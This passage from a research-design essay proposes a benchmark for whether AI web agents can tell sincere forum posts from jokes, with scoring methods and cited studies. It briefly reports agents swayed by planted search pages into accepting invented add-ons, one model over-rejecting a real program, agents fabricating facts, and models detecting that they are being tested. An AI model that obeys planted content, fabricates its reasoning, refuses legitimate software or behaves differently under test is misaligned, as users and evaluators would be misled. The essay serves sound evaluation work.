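The tester could recruit members of several forums to write on private copies of those forums. To produce sincere posts, some members would try to fix paper jams in a simulated printer on a web page and then report what happened. In half of these sessions, the jams would stop by coincidence soon after the person changed a setting. The posts should stay off the public web, since the papers about bixonimania, an invented eye disease, ended up in the medical literature.

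For jokes, the tester could adapt a method from Jang and Frassinelli (2024), *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*. They described everyday situations to 188 people, such as a friend giving you a watering can when you own no plants, and let them reply however they liked. Participants rated how sarcastic each of their replies was, from 1 to 6, only after they had replied to every situation. Nobody had asked them to be sarcastic, but by their own ratings 31% of the 7,040 replies were sarcastic.

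Each author would then say whether they meant readers to believe the post and whether they believed it themselves. The tester should use the second answer to label the post sincere or insincere, even if it was paid for, and should record any payment separately.

The users' questions can come from real forums too. Goyal and colleagues had a model condense Reddit posts into short queries, because people rarely paste a whole post into a search box. The tester could condense posts the same way and replace real product names with invented ones.

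As a human baseline, other members of the same forum would judge the posts with the same context the agent gets. Their judgments would show what an informed reader could work out. If people from outside the forum also judge the posts, the difference between the two groups shows how much the forum's common ground helps.

### Removing context piece by piece

An agent given the full page sees the forum's name and rules, the comment above the post, the replies, the date and the writer's earlier posts. The tester can remove one of these at a time and measure how much worse the agent becomes at telling sincere posts from jokes. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) did this with information about the people who wrote Chinese posts. Its sarcasm detector performed worst without data on how often the writer had been sarcastic before.

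Removing one piece at a time can miss cues that overlap. If the forum's name and the replies both reveal a joke, an agent that uses both will do just as well when only one is removed. The tester should therefore also start from the bare post and add one piece at a time. Five pieces make only 32 combinations, so the tester may be able to try them all on some items.

A missing forum name may itself make an agent suspicious, so it is better to swap some details than to delete them. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often. They swapped the two sources' track records and changed nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol also identified the more reliable source and switched its choice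 every time.

An agent may recognize a joke when asked about it and still rely on the joke in its answer, so the test should separately measure the agent's judgment of the author, its answer and its action. The tester should collect these measurements in separate conversations, because asking "Is this author sincere?" hints to the agent that something may be wrong.

In a more realistic version, the agent starts with only the passage and must open the thread to see the rest. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that included moderating an imitation of Reddit, where the decisive evidence was often in a user's history. On these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions but 28.0% for its reasoning, so it often reached a good decision without the right grounds. Across all tasks, 12.6% of runs included fabricated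 facts. The tester should therefore check the record of pages the agent opened rather than rely on the agent's account of what it read.

### Scoring the stated probability

The agent states a probability *q* that the author is sincere, and the author's label gives *y*, which is 1 for a sincere post and 0 otherwise. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference over all *N* posts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q* − *y*)²

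Lower scores are better. When an agent states a 0.9 probability that a post is sincere, it adds 0.01 to the sum if the post is sincere and 0.81 if it is a joke. Always stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

The score combines two abilities. Suppose half the posts in a test are sincere. An agent states 0.9 for half of the posts, of which 80% are sincere, and 0.3 for the rest, of which 20% are sincere. Its Brier score is 0.17, which splits into three parts:

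- *Reliability* is the average squared gap between what the agent stated and how often it was right. Both gaps are 0.1, so this part is 0.01.
- *Resolution* measures how far the agent's groups differ from the overall share of sincere posts. The groups are 80% and 20% sincere, each 0.3 away from 50%, so this part is 0.09.
- *Uncertainty* depends only on the mix of posts. With half of them sincere, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

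The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25. This agent's probabilities are nearly right for each group, so it would improve its score most by separating sincere posts from jokes more sharply.

Scores from tests with different mixes of sincere posts and jokes are not comparable. On a forum where 95% of posts are sincere, an agent that always gives a 0.95 probability of sincerity gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without reading any posts. The proposed test also contains far more jokes than most forums, so an agent that expects few jokes would do badly even if that expectation is accurate for most forums.

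The tester can avoid this by telling the agent what share of the posts are sincere. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar sentence with models that had to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The stated share of AI texts was 20%, 50% or 80%, which should make a model readier to give one answer but no better at telling the texts apart. Varying the stated share of sincere posts would show whether an agent uses base rates at all.

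The wording of the question can also affect an agent's answer. Dong and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they checked were reluctant to approve actions mainly because they preferred to answer "No". In half the runs, the tester should ask for the probability that the author is sincere, and in the other half, for the probability that the author is not sincere.

### Scoring the change in the answer

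An agent *accepts* a post if its answer presents the post's claim as true because of the post. Counting acceptances alone can be misleading, since an agent that accepts few jokes may be good at recognizing them or may reject nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Let *H* be the share of sincere posts that the agent accepts, and *F* the share of jokes. Discrimination is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), the measure that Basta and colleagues used for corrections from users. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how suspicious the agent is overall:

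*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

As before, *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. The agent leans toward rejecting posts when *c* is positive and toward accepting them when *c* is negative. The table compares two imaginary models. A model is right when it accepts a sincere post or rejects a joke.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere posts accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Jokes accepted | 30% | 5% |
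| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| Right if 95% of posts are sincere | 89% | 62% |
| Right if 50% are sincere | 80% | 78% |
| Right if 20% are sincere | 74% | 88% |

The models are about equally good at telling sincere posts from jokes, but B rejects far more posts overall. Out of 1,000 posts on a forum where 95% are sincere, B accepts about 12 fewer jokes than A and rejects 285 more sincere posts. B is the better choice there only if accepting a joke does more than about 23 times as much harm as rejecting a sincere post. A report that gave only the share of jokes accepted would leave out the rejected sincere posts and make B look six times as good as A.

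The difference in discrimination between A and B is too small to matter. With 300 sincere posts and 300 jokes, the margin of error on each *d*′ would be roughly 0.25, but the difference in *c* would still be clear. A developer can make B less suspicious by changing its instructions, while a model that can't tell jokes from sincere posts needs better training or more context.

In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. But according to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), a later reanalysis found that in all but two cases the game had made people more suspicious of headlines in general, without helping them tell true from false. One of the exceptions was a study in India that used different headlines before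 and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. This time the game had no detectable effect on either suspicion or the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The tester of an agent should likewise make sure that the sincere posts don't contain easier claims than the jokes. The matched pairs do this automatically.

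Models sometimes change their answers without new evidence. When Basta and colleagues asked models to double-check, the models abandoned up to 21% of their correct answers. The tester should therefore add an irrelevant post in some runs and measure how often the answer changes.

These formulas also don't work when an agent accepts every post or none, because *z* is then infinite. Researchers usually add half a post to each count to avoid this, but the result is still weak evidence of the agent's ability. The formulas also assume that an agent's impressions of sincere posts vary as much as its impressions of jokes. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption about three small models' confidence in their own answers and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. A tester should always publish *H* and *F* along with *d*′ and *c*.

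### Scoring the action

In the last part of the test, the agent can change the printer's settings itself, ask the user first, look for the manual or do nothing. The test should present the same post with different stakes. Changing the setting on one home printer does little harm if the advice is wrong, but changing it on all 400 printers in an office could disrupt a day's work. Under the action threshold described earlier, the agent should need less evidence to act at home than in the office.

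An agent's answers don't reliably predict its actions. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted misleading pages in search results and counted how often 13 models recommended the product those pages promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of cases. They then ran a small extra test in which a recommendation became a command to install software. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude made the opposite mistake, rejecting a real program in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages.

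The tester needs to weight the results before using them to choose an agent. Half of the sincere posts in the test are false, which is probably far more than on most forums. Suppose acting on a working fix gains 1 unit and acting on a false claim loses 3. An agent that acted on every sincere post would lose an average of 1 unit per post in the test, but would gain 0.2 units per post on a real forum where 80% of sincere advice is right. The tester can record the results for each kind of post separately, then weight them to match the forum where the agent will work.

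### What could make the results misleading

Any current model has probably read about the glue recipe, so rejecting it doesn't show that the model can recognize a new joke. Using invented products helps, as does filtering out questions the model can answer without searching. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), whose small artificial internet was described earlier, discarded any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. This filter would not work for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guessed would answer at least two of four attempts correctly 69% of the time. The tester should ask an open question, such as which setting stops the jams. Part of the test should stay private, since later models may train on anything made public.

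A model may also detect that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models also distinguished the two internally. A model that suspected a trick might reject more posts, though neither result shows that models treat posts differently in a test. The matched pairs offer some protection, because suspicion should affect both posts in a pair and so change *c* more than *d*′. To make the test less obvious, the tester can mix the items with ordinary questions that contain no jokes. Another model can then rate how artificial each conversation looks, and the tester can check whether results differ on the most natural ones.

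Machine-written sarcasm may make the test too easy, since it can be much easier to recognize than human sarcasm, as the detector that Reichman and colleagues trained on rewritten passages suggests. Jokes that people write to order may be unnatural too. A simple program trained only on the words of the posts can serve as a check. If it can tell the jokes from the sincere posts in pairs it hasn't seen, an agent could pass the test without understanding the context. The jokes should also come from several kinds of forum. Jang and Frassinelli found that sarcasm was aggressive in online debates and often self-deprecating on Twitter, which helps explain why detectors trained on one collection work poorly on another.

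Finally, people disagree about what counts as a joke. The three readers who labeled tweets for Oprea and Magdy agreed only modestly, with each pair scoring between 0.36 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The author of a post knows best what they intended, but sometimes no one else can tell. The tester should keep each reader's judgment, as *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) does in a competition for programs that learn from disagreement. An agent's failure to spot a joke is more excusable if the forum's own members also missed it than if they all got it.

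### What existing benchmarks already have

Several benchmarks could supply parts of the design. *SealQA* (2025) asks questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or irrelevant results. *Web$hell* (2026) reports answer accuracy on 254 SealQA questions, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a misread joke or an honest mistake. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) warns that the answers to real-world questions can change or leak into training data. *ReSeek* (2025) avoids leaks by using fictitious people and things in a fixed collection of documents.

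Two other tests are related, one on satire and one on sources. *Phare* (2025) checks whether models repeat satirical answers as fact, but the models answer from memory. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives models equally plausible but conflicting facts from newspapers, governments and social media. This isolates the effect of the source, but not the effect of the author's intention.

The table lists the tests with the most to contribute.

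| Test | What it already has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | Invented facts, stated confidence and a human baseline | Jokes and paid posts, not just false articles |
| Zhang, Jiang and Lu | Swapped cues, with recognition and influence measured separately | Authors who don't mean what they write |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues | Runs without planted pages, and tests of both answers and actions | Misleading posts that nobody aimed at the agent |
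| Sakib and colleagues | Evidence hidden in threads and user histories | Factual questions, and authors' own labels |
| Zeng and colleagues | Real Reddit posts | Labels for what authors meant, in place of labels for a post's effect on GPT-4 |
| Jang and Frassinelli | Authors' and readers' labels, with context | A user's question that the reply seems to answer |

The human baseline in Shah and Ozgur's test also shows that such a test can be fair, because people could find the evidence they needed to answer. Using the same search tool as the models, they answered 98% of a sample of questions correctly, and 93% when a false article topped the results. On the full set, GPT-5 scored 65% without the false article and 18% with it. The sample of questions given to people was small and came from one of the four artificial worlds.

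A pilot could save labeling work by starting with Jang and Frassinelli's replies, which their writers have already labeled. A tester would pick the replies that contain a factual claim and, for each one, write a question that the claim seems to answer. The tester would then compare an agent's answers when it sees only the reply with its answers when it also sees the situation that prompted the reply.
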